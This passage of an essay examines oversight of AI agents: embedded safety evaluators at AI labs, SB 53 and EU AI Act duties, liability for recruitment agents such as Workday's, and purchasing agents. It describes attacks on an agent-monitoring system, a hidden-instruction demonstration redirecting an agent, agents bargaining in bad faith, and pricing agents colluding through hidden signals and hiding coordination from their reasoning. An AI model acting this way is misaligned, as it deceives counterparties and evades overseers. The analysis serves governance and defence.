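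Apollo Research's terms for interviews are harder to judge. Suppose an engineer mentions that nobody reads a monitoring system's alerts at weekends. Under the rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal. The rule keeps gossip out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI early warning of what the assessors have heard. Employees may also be reluctant to raise problems, because Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff who are not on an approved list.

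Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. A pilot is a reasonable way to start, but it is much less than Altman promised.

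Goodfire may do useful safety work, but the public should not count it as a fourth inspector, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

### What the law requires

These arrangements are voluntary, though several laws address internal use. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.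 Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks.

Under SB 53, the state receives the company's summaries but not the evidence behind them, and the public cannot obtain the summaries because the law exempts them from records requests. The law doesn't require outside inspection, so a company only has to explain how it uses third parties. It can redact trade secrets from what it publishes if it keeps the original for five years and describes, as far as secrecy allows, what it removed and why. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably survive a challenge.

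The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. The code asks developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and in most cases to bring in independent evaluators. Developers must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models. They can redact that copy only on the basis of national security law, so the AI Office can read more than METR's audience can.

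However, the report is due only when the company puts the model on the European market, which may never happen with Model 2. A recital to the AI Act exempts models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. It is therefore unclear how the Act treats an internal-only model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models and have a dangerous one withdrawn from the market, though withdrawal would change little for a model that was never on the market.

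The SAFE AI Act, proposed in the US Congress, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In early December it was only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but that rule alone wouldn't cover a model the company keeps for internal use.

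### Whether inspection is worth its cost

A developer's own staff know its systems best, and METR needed Anthropic's researchers to explain what the numbers meant. METR's whole study of acceleration took about 28 person-weeks, which is too little time for any team to learn how a frontier laboratory works without help.

Developers can know a system well and still miss its faults. METR's *Updates* describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Two outsiders, one of them from METR, later did the same at OpenAI. Staff can also misjudge their own progress. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice the old rate. These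 figures measure different things, so somebody has to keep them separate. These cases don't prove that outsiders are generally better at finding faults, since nobody has counted the faults they missed.

Each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nothing sensitive was taken, but it called both incidents near misses. Having outside reviewers work on the developer's premises and equipment reduces this risk, but it also gives the developer control over the conditions in which they work.

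The assessors' dependence on the company is the hardest drawback to remove. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic and is funded by donations, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company. But METR received free use of the models, and some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

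METR is a limited check on Anthropic, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that it is no check at all. METR told the public that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold, which the August report had not done, and Anthropic could not prevent this. METR can inform people and embarrass the company, but only Anthropic can decide to restrict Model 2. The benefits of inspection seem to outweigh the risk of theft, at least for assessors who work on site. A bigger weakness is that nobody with the power to intervene has to read the evidence that Anthropic removed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal that Congress subpoena it. Under a permanent arrangement, a public body would receive the full text in confidence and could order a company to stop, without politicians having to ask for the evidence each time.

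### An ordinary company's internal agents

Few companies need six resident evaluators, because few run agents that could cause a catastrophe. But the insurer from the earlier examples might use an internal agent to refuse doubtful claims. A customer sees only the refusal letter. The claims department configured the agent, holds the logs and reports to the board on how well it works, so the department has the same opportunity as Anthropic to understate a problem.

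The insurer can copy the useful parts cheaply. Somebody from outside the claims department, perhaps an external auditor, should choose which records to examine and have the right to tell the board if the department withheld any. The full findings should go to people who can switch the agent off, such as the board's audit committee. The insurer has a much weaker argument for secrecy than Anthropic, since a list of refused claims would not help anyone build a more powerful AI. The files contain personal data, however, so the auditor may have to read them on the insurer's premises. The insurer cannot give the auditor evidence about how the model was trained, because the supplier has it.

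Suppose the agent refused 10,000 claims last year. The auditor draws 300 of them at random and finds that 6 were wrongly refused. That is 2 per cent, which suggests about 200 wrong refusals over the year, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 430. If the claims department had picked the 300 files, the result would mean very little. The committee needs the files as well as the percentage. If all six wrong refusals involved handwritten receipts, the committee could have staff take over claims with such receipts the same day and reopen the old ones.

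## A recruitment agent bought from a supplier: dividing duties

An employer that buys an agent to rank job applicants is in much the same position as the insurer's auditor, because its supplier holds much of the evidence. The supplier chose the model, designed the scoring and may have the only complete logs. The employer decides who gets the job, and it is often the only company a rejected applicant has heard of. The EU's AI Act divides duties between them largely according to what each controls. A court in California is considering whether applicants can hold the supplier itself liable.

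### X0PA's agents and the companies behind them

X0PA sells recruitment software in which agents score and rank applicants and help with interviews. In its case study for IMDA, X0PA says that people make the decisions at key stages such as shortlisting and final selection. Recruiters see a matching score and the reasons for each ranking, and they can override it. X0PA also trains them to recognise the agents' weaknesses. An agent may misread an unusual career, give a less reliable score to someone with little recorded history, or miss something about how a candidate communicates.

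The recruiter's decision at shortlisting protects only the applicants whose files they read. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads the top 40 files, nobody assesses a good candidate whom the agent ranked 200th because of a six-year career break. To find such mistakes, the employer would also have to read a random sample of the lower-ranked files. X0PA's account includes no error rates or information on how often recruiters override the agents.

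IMDA divides an agent's supply chain into six roles. X0PA's case study doesn't name the company's own suppliers, so the examples of what each role controls are illustrative.

| Role | In this case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | How the model behaves; when a version changes or disappears |
| Platform provider | The service on which the agent runs | Hosting, storage and some of the logs |
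| Tool provider | The maker of a program that extracts text from CVs, for example | What the agent receives from that tool |
| System provider | X0PA | Choice of model, scoring method, instructions, what recruiters see |
| Deployer | The employer | Whether to use the agent, for which jobs, with what criteria, and who reviews its work |
| End user | The recruiter | Which files to open and which rankings to override |

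Applicants whom the agent only ranks have the most to lose, but they do not appear in this chain. A fault several companies away can also harm them. If the text extractor drops the second page of a CV, the agent may credit a candidate with 5 years of experience instead of 15 and give a sensible explanation for the low score. The employer can complain to X0PA but probably has no contract with the extractor's maker.

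### Whether a buyer and its supplier deploy one agent

Reid and colleagues treat a deployer and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent, so an agent bought from X0PA stays under single-organisation governance. They say an organisation in that setting has "unilateral reach over the whole", but a buyer often lacks it.

Suppose X0PA switches to a newer model, and an applicant who ranked 12th on Monday ranks 60th on Tuesday with the same CV. The recruiter never opens the applicant's file. The employer can stop using the agent, but it can't bring back the old model and may not know about the switch. If the applicant complains and X0PA won't release its logs, the employer can't tell whether the model, the text extractor or its own job criteria caused the drop.

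The idea of joint deployment is useful for the applicant, who received one decision and should not have to work out how many companies contributed to it. But it could mislead the employer into assuming that it has all the controls of a firm that built its own agent. The employer would do better to go through those controls before buying and note which it can use alone, which it has to request, and which the supplier keeps.

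X0PA can also use recruiters' overrides to improve its system. The case study doesn't specify whether X0PA keeps each customer's feedback separate. If it pools the feedback, one employer's dislike of career breaks could lower the ranking of another employer's applicants. The supplier and all its customers would then jointly shape the agent, though most of those customers have never dealt with one another.

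### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this year's amendments kept both definitions. A provider's location makes no difference, so the Act would cover X0PA if it sold its agent to an employer in the EU.

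The Act's Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use, covering systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but never those that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. An agent that ranks applicants does this, so X0PA could not avoid the high-risk rules on the grounds that a person makes the final selection.

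Most of the technical duties fall on the provider. It has to manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works, and build in logging and human oversight. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements, before it registers the system and applies the CE mark. For recruitment systems, the provider does this assessment without an outside body. The mark is therefore the provider's own declaration, and a careful buyer would ask to see the tests behind it.

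The deployer's main duties are in Article 26. An employer using the agent has to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure the input data is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data;
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it poses a serious risk;
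- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it uses the agent in decisions about them.

If the agent also affects existing staff, the employer has to inform them and their representatives beforehand, under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*.

An adviser writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that many deployers dismissed such duties as "the vendor's job". Some of the duties do depend on who has control. The employer has to keep only the logs it controls, so if X0PA stores them all, the duty to keep them is X0PA's. That rule makes sense for storage, but it can leave the employer with no logs to show a court. The Act also entitles a rejected applicant in many cases to an explanation of the agent's role in the decision, and the employer has to give it even if only the supplier knows what that role was.

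### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for recruitment and the other uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to launch early and change little.

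An employer still has to consider the law before then. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). A supplier must therefore design an interview agent so that candidates know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned systems that infer emotions at work, and the Commission applies the ban to recruitment. Laws on discrimination and data protection apply regardless of the new date.

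There is little official guidance on agents. The Act's definition of an AI system covers them, since it includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy". *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list of planned guidelines, which includes the division of responsibilities along the supply chain and the meaning of a substantial modification. Both topics matter to anyone who buys an agent and adjusts it. Until the Commission publishes these guidelines, the most detailed official advice for such a buyer may be IMDA's, which has no legal force in the EU.

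### Three ways to acquire the same agent

Under Article 25, an employer that deploys a supplier's agent becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives a system that was not high-risk a high-risk purpose. The employer then takes on the provider's duties.

| Version | Provider | What the employer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Used as supplied | X0PA | The deployer's duties |
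| Substantially modified | The employer | Both sets of duties, with X0PA's cooperation |
| Built in-house | The employer | Both sets of duties, with written agreements with its suppliers |

Even in the simplest case, an employer could become the provider by renaming the interview agent and putting its own logo on it to match the careers page. However, the employer's contract with X0PA can allocate the duties differently.

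A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers these changes likely to be substantial if the original assessment did not anticipate them.

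Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it every year on recent applications, or change the scoring weights through a menu the supplier provides. I think the wider range of jobs would probably cause the most trouble, because the supplier assessed the system for entry-level work.

The menu is less likely to, since the supplier presumably planned for customers to use it. If the supplier itself replaces the underlying model, it remains the provider and must repeat its assessment if the change is substantial. The employer's legal position stays the same, but its own tests of the old version may not show how the new one behaves.

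CERRE points out that the provider decides how broadly to define its original assessment. Many later changes count as planned under a broad assessment, while a customer who departs from a narrow one may become the provider without realising. An employer should therefore read the scope of the assessment before signing the contract.

An employer that becomes the provider gains some rights. Under the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. An ordinary deployer has no equivalent right to technical access, so an employer that uses the agent unchanged may be entitled to learn less about it than one that rebuilds it.

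An employer that builds the agent for its own use is a provider too, because the Act treats first use within the company as putting a system into service. It has to assess, document and register the agent. It also needs a written agreement with the companies that supply its model and tools, setting out what information and technical access they will give it. This requirement does not apply to open-source tools other than general-purpose models.

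Many firms will become providers by accident. A company that licenses a general chat assistant and builds a CV-filtering tool on it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose, which makes the company a provider. The assistant's supplier can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The position is less clear if HR staff only ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare two candidates' degrees.

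Responsibility is even harder to assign when a general office agent does recruitment work without anyone having decided to deploy a recruitment system. For example, a manager might ask the agent to "sort out the vacancy in accounts", and it might find the applications, rank them and draft the rejections. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from an agent's own behaviour, and asks for guidance on who would be responsible. In the meantime, the employer can avoid the problem by blocking the agent's access to the applications folder.

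### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, an American supplier of HR systems. Every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Chang (2026) explains the theory behind the case in *Algorithm as Agent*. American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. If employers delegate the screening of applicants to Workday, Workday could be their agent and directly liable.

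In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. Lin reasoned that Workday's software, as Mobley described it, took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A spreadsheet that an employer used to filter out everyone over 40 would be different, because its maker would have no part in the decision.

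The law of agency normally requires the principal to have control over the agent, yet employers can't inspect how Workday's software scores people. Chang argues that a right of control is enough, and that employers have one because they can switch features off, audit or override the results, or cancel the contract. These powers would let an employer stop the software but not correct it. They may satisfy the legal test, but they don't show that the employer could have prevented a biased ranking.

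For systems like X0PA's, which leave decisions to recruiters, Chang would count the supplier as an agent if recruiters almost never depart from the ranking, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several. A supplier's liability would then depend on how often its customers' staff override its rankings, which gives it a good reason to track the overrides. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to credit scores in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision under data protection law if lenders relied on it heavily.

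In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people over 40 could choose to join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. Workday later argued that the federal age law doesn't allow applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal the point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June Workday had also failed to get the California-law claims dismissed.

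The latest dispute is about who may sue together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. It argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of these people, and that each customer chooses which features to switch on and whom to reject. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated.

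Workday also argues that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age, but Workday points out that the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include age, so much of the case may depend on records that nobody kept.

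### What a contract can secure

An employer can avoid that position by settling four matters before it buys. The employer needs records showing whether the agent scored each applicant, which version did so, what score it gave and whether a recruiter opened the file. The contract should let the employer export these records and keep them for as long as an applicant could bring a claim, which may be longer than six months. IMDA advises buyers to also ask for logs of the agent's tool calls and access history.

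The employer also needs notice before the supplier changes the model or the scoring. With 30 days' notice and access to both versions, the employer could run 300 past applications through each and compare the two lists of top 30 applicants. If 12 names differed, a recruiter could read those applications before the employer accepted the update. The employer would need a lawful basis for keeping the old applications. The supplier may not be able to promise 30 days' notice unless its own contract with the model developer gives it at least that much.

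Limits on data use should cover CVs, interview recordings and recruiters' overrides. An employer might let X0PA use overrides to improve the rankings it produces for that employer, but not for other customers. However, a supplier that learns from only one employer will improve more slowly.

Liability is the hardest term to negotiate. Suppose 200 applicants win €5,000 each because of a fault in the scoring, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fee of €60,000. The employer owes €1 million and recovers 6 per cent of it. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with its customers. A large retailer may get a good one, while a firm with 50 employees will probably have to accept standard terms. The AI Act provides for voluntary model contract terms, but these are for providers and their suppliers, so a small buyer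 could at most borrow from them. If a supplier refuses the terms an employer needs, IMDA advises finding another supplier, building the agent in-house or using it for fewer tasks.

A contract gives the employer a remedy only after the supplier has broken it, so some limits are better set in software. The drug company MSD confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that supplier's own platform by default, because a supplier tests its agent within its own product but may not test it in combination with other suppliers' products. Under this rule, a recruitment agent could rank applicants, but without an approved exception it could not search staff email for opinions about them, book interviews in the company calendar or create a payroll record for the person hired.

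MSD's rule limits the damage an agent can do elsewhere in the company, but it does not address an unfair ranking, which happens entirely inside the supplier's platform.

### Who should answer to the applicant

One view is that each duty should fall on the party that controls the relevant part of the system. X0PA can correct a fault in its scoring once for all its customers, while no employer can correct it even for itself. Making employers responsible for the supplier's training data would create a lot of paperwork but correct few faults. The AI Act mostly assigns duties according to control.

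Dividing duties works less well for compensation, because two companies' choices can combine to cause one harm. Suppose 500 people under 40 and 500 people over 40 apply for jobs. With a cut-off of 70 points, 200 younger and 160 older applicants reach the shortlist. The older group's success rate is 80 per cent of the younger group's, which just meets a rule of thumb that US regulators use to detect disparate impact. The employer then raises the cut-off to 80 points. Only 100 younger and 60 older applicants get through, and the ratio falls to 60 per cent. The supplier's scores already favoured younger people, and the employer's setting widened the gap. An expert might take months to divide the blame, and a rejected applicant should not have to wait for the answer or pay for it.

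Alternatively, the employer, as deployer, could be fully liable to the applicant and recover what it can from its supplier. The applicant would then have a single, known party to claim against. The employer chose the agent and profits from it, much as Air Canada did with its chatbot, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to choose carefully. European discrimination law already tends in this direction. Once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information could count against it. An employer that can't get its supplier's logs would struggle to defend itself.

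The weakness of this approach is that money may be hard to recover from the supplier, which may have capped its liability, gone bankrupt or withheld the records that would prove its fault. The supplier then has little financial reason to fix the scoring. New EU rules on product liability, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, won't help much because they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data rather than a lost job.

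It would be better to combine the two approaches, making the employer fully answerable to the applicant while regulators hold each company to the duties that match its control. In disputes between the companies, a supplier that withholds its logs should have to prove that the fault was not in its part of the system. A liability cap should not protect the supplier from the cost of faults that only it could have fixed. Large firms can already write these terms into their contracts, but small firms would need the law to impose them.

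Applicants also need a direct claim against the supplier in cases like Mobley's. Without one, someone rejected by 100 employers would have to sue each of them separately, and a single rejection proves very little. If the same software caused the rejections, the pattern would show up most clearly in the supplier's records.

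## Purchasing agents and the Amazon–Perplexity dispute: dealing with another organisation

An employer and the supplier of its recruitment agent can settle many of their duties in a contract before the agent starts work. A purchasing agent, however, has to deal with sellers whose interests oppose its own company's, and who may use agents too. The buyer controls only its own side. If its agent and the seller's agree on a bad deal, the buyer can't cancel it alone, and a court may well hold the buyer to it.

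### A spending limit that changed too late

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that sends an agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace, where the sellers also use agents. The company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Meanwhile, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit, say $16,000.

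Suppose first that the seller is another division of the same company. Both divisions answer to one chief executive and keep their logs in one system. Unless they are separate subsidiaries, they are also the same legal person, so their deal is only an entry in the company's books. An outside seller changes almost everything that happens after the mistake:

| | Two divisions of one company | Two companies |
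|---|---|---|
| Reversing the purchase | The chief executive cancels it, even if the selling division objects | The seller has to agree, or the buyer has to win a dispute |
| Evidence | One set of logs covers both agents | Each company has its own logs and may refuse to share them |
| Testing beforehand | The company runs both agents together and cuts the limit halfway through | The buyer has to imitate the seller's agent, unless the seller cooperates |
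| Remedy | The loss moves from one budget to another | The buyer pays for the servers, compensates the seller or negotiates a settlement |

The original fault is the same in both cases, and the buyer can correct it alone by checking the limit again just before the agent commits and requiring a person to approve large sums. A firm needs both controls for its internal payments anyway, but they matter more when the seller is another company, because the buyer has fewer ways to correct a mistake afterwards.

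Reid and colleagues suggest two further controls that need shared rules. Both agents could send a structured statement of the terms before they commit, so that people on each side could check them. The marketplace could also hold every deal for a cooling-off period. A day's delay would have helped this buyer only if someone had compared the $16,000 with the new limit, so the company would still need an alert. The seller would also have to keep the servers in reserve during the delay. If prices fell overnight, a buyer could cancel and order the same servers more cheaply, so the marketplace would have to charge for cancellations or restrict the reasons for them.

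### When an agent's deal binds the company

Under most existing law, a deal made by a buyer's agent counts even if no person approved it. In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 similarly allows electronic agents to form contracts, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

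The law treats an AI agent as something its user operates, not as an agent in the older legal sense, such as an employee or broker, who can hold authority and answer for exceeding it. The buyer chose to send the AI agent into the marketplace with a $20,000 limit, and the seller couldn't have known about the correction to $10,000. A company that let a person appear to have authority to buy would generally be bound too. The $10,000 limit therefore determines what the agent should have done, but it probably doesn't release the buyer from the contract.

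If the buyer refuses the servers and the seller resells them for $14,000, the seller can usually claim the $2,000 difference and its extra costs. Paying this may cost the buyer less than keeping servers it doesn't need. In the EU, consumers who buy online usually have 14 days to withdraw, but companies that buy from each other have no such general right.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whether trades made by programs on a cryptocurrency exchange were so strange that the other side should have realised something was wrong. After a fault on the exchange, B2C2's program sold ether for about 250 times the market price. Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the trades the next day, and the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing them. It found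 that the programmer had not expected to profit from someone else's mistake.

That approach is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote its offers in advance. A court might look instead at the manager who set the limit, the engineer who wrote the instructions, or anyone who watched the negotiation. The United Nations commission on trade law offered an alternative in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under one of its provisions, a company cannot rely on an action by the other side's system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the company knew, or should have known, this. A seller could therefore rely on a $16,000 purchase by an agent with a $20,000 limit, but probably not on a $160,000 purchase of the same servers.

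### Records that don't join up

Suppose the buyer says its agent withdrew the offer before the seller accepted. The buyer's log shows a withdrawal at 14:02, and the seller's log shows an acceptance at 14:01 and the withdrawal's arrival at 14:03. If the seller's clock was two minutes slow, the seller accepted after the buyer sent the withdrawal. Neither log is enough to establish which came first, even if both companies are honest. The logs may also use different names for the same agent.

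Each company can keep complete logs and set its clocks correctly, but joining the two sets of logs requires arrangements that neither company can create alone. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system that ties each agent to a company, a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and digital signatures with which each company vouches for its own entries. A signature stops a company from later producing a different version of an entry, though it doesn't prove that the event happened as described. A marketplace that stamped each message with its own clock would have settled the dispute about 14:02.

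According to IMDA, Terminal 3's payroll agent works under a monthly spending ceiling, and the company records every step the agent takes on a tamper-proof ledger, including actions its hardware blocks. A buyer could use the same method to prove what its agent had permission to do. The buyer could also show the seller a signed credential before the deal, but if the credential stated a $20,000 ceiling, the seller would know it could ask for that much.

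Reid and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that could avoid this by confirming a claim without revealing the figures behind it. The seller could ask whether $16,000 is within the agent's authority and get only a yes or a no. With eight such questions, however, it could find any ceiling up to $20,000 to within about $80 by halving the range each time. The buyer should therefore answer only once, for the final price. The answer also has to be current, because a credential issued on Monday would still confirm the $20,000 limit after the manager had cut it on Wednesday. Short expiry times reduce that problem but require new credentials throughout a long negotiation.

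Two companies can also interpret matching records differently. Suppose both agents enter Friday as the delivery date and $16,000 as the price. The seller means that the servers will leave its warehouse on Friday and that the price excludes tax. The buyer expects the servers to reach its office on Friday and the price to include tax. At a tax rate of 10 per cent, the invoice comes to $17,600. A structured form, which prevents many misreadings inside one company, doesn't help here because both agents filled in every field.

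The buyer can instruct its agent to state the exact terms before committing, for example ten servers delivered to the Sydney office by 5 p.m. on Friday for $16,000 including tax. That may be enough for a single purchase. A marketplace with thousands of companies needs common definitions in its rules, and a procedure for deciding whose interpretation applies when the definitions don't cover a case.

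### Agents with opposed interests

In the AI Village, four agents wasted days on an invented contact list even though they shared a goal. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent, by contrast, have a reason to mislead each other. The seller's agent might falsely claim that another customer has offered $17,000. Reid and colleagues report that agents in simulated trading have bargained in bad faith without being instructed to. A company may have promised fair dealing under the marketplace's terms, but its agent decides what that promise means as it negotiates.

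The more capable agent also has an advantage in negotiations. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which stronger agents got significantly better outcomes against weaker ones. A small firm with a cheap, weaker model could therefore lose a little on every purchase, even if neither side breaks a rule.

The buyer can protect itself by limiting what its agent knows. If software outside the agent checks each deal against the price ceiling, the agent doesn't need to know the ceiling and can't be talked into revealing it, though it may waste time on deals that the software rejects. The buyer should also keep its negotiations with different sellers separate. Otherwise, the agent may disclose one seller's confidential quote to another, and the buyer can't undo the disclosure.

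A seller's agent might also send a link or suggest moving the conversation to a different service, where the buyer's controls and the marketplace's rules may not apply. In a demonstration, the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection, through which an OpenClaw bot then took messages from an attacker's bot. A software-enforced list of permitted connections would have blocked this. The buyer's agent should treat links from a seller as information, never as instructions.

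Other protections depend on the marketplace. It can ban false claims about rival bids, appoint an arbitrator and publish each seller's record. But a dishonest seller can build trust with small deals and cheat on a big one. Suppose it completes 20 sales of $500 honestly and then takes $50,000 for servers it never delivers. It has completed 95 per cent of its sales, but only 17 per cent of their total value. A marketplace that publishes only the first figure would make this seller look reliable. If the seller can return under a new name, buyers won't see its old record at all.

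### What Walmart got from automated negotiation

Walmart has used negotiating software from the company Pactum with real suppliers for several years. Walmart sets the software's bargaining limits. According to Reid and colleagues, people still represent the suppliers. Remko van Hoek and colleagues, including a Walmart executive, described the results in the *Harvard Business Review* article *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022).

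The pilot began in Canada in 2021 with 89 suppliers of goods and services that Walmart uses itself rather than resells. The software reached agreement with 64 per cent of them, compared with a target of 20 per cent, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5 per cent and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. When it later used the software in other countries as well, 68 per cent of suppliers agreed and the average saving was 3 per cent.

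Walmart has too many suppliers for its buyers to bargain with each one, so these figures compare the software with very little negotiation. They don't show that the software negotiates better than a person would. The pilot also predates today's language-model agents and used a much more structured conversation, so it is better evidence for bargaining within fixed limits than for letting an agent choose its own tactics.

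Walmart's gains are partly its suppliers' losses. A supplier that waits ten extra days for a $100,000 payment and borrows at 8 per cent a year pays about $220 in interest. The person negotiating for the supplier can judge whether the deal is worth that cost, and can refuse it or make a counter-offer. If suppliers replaced those people with agents, each supplier would have to set its own limits, because Walmart's limits are there to protect Walmart.

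### Prices that rise together

Sometimes the companies that run the agents both profit at their customers' expense. Suppose two sellers buy a product for $80 and let agents set their prices. At $90, each sells 500 units a week and makes $5,000. At $100, each sells 450 and makes $9,000. If one cut its price to $95 while the other stayed at $100 for a week, it would sell 950 units and make $14,250. But if the rival's agent matches the cut within an hour, the first seller gets only about $85 of that profit before both are stuck at $95, each making about $7,100 a week.

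An agent that tries this a few times can learn that price cuts don't raise profits, while price rises often do because the rival follows. The two agents never need to communicate. Reid and colleagues call this tacit collusion and point out that no company has to intend it. They cite Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Where only two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent. Agents built on language models have reached similar results in simulations, though the petrol stations' algorithms were not language models.

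In the United States and the EU, competition law mainly prohibits agreements between rivals. A company that decides on its own to match a competitor's price usually breaks no law, so it is unclear whether the two sellers have broken it. Agents may also collude openly, by discussing prices, or secretly, by hiding signals in the wording of a message or the last digits of a bid. Both look more like an agreement, though a secret signal would be hard to find.

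Each seller can read its agent's reasoning and see that its margin has doubled while its costs have stayed the same, but it has little reason to look because the agent is making it money. If the seller penalises the agent whenever its reasoning mentions coordination, the agent may learn to omit this and still keep the price at $100. Reid and colleagues therefore want the marketplace to require monitoring for all sellers and to suspend agents whose prices move together suspiciously.

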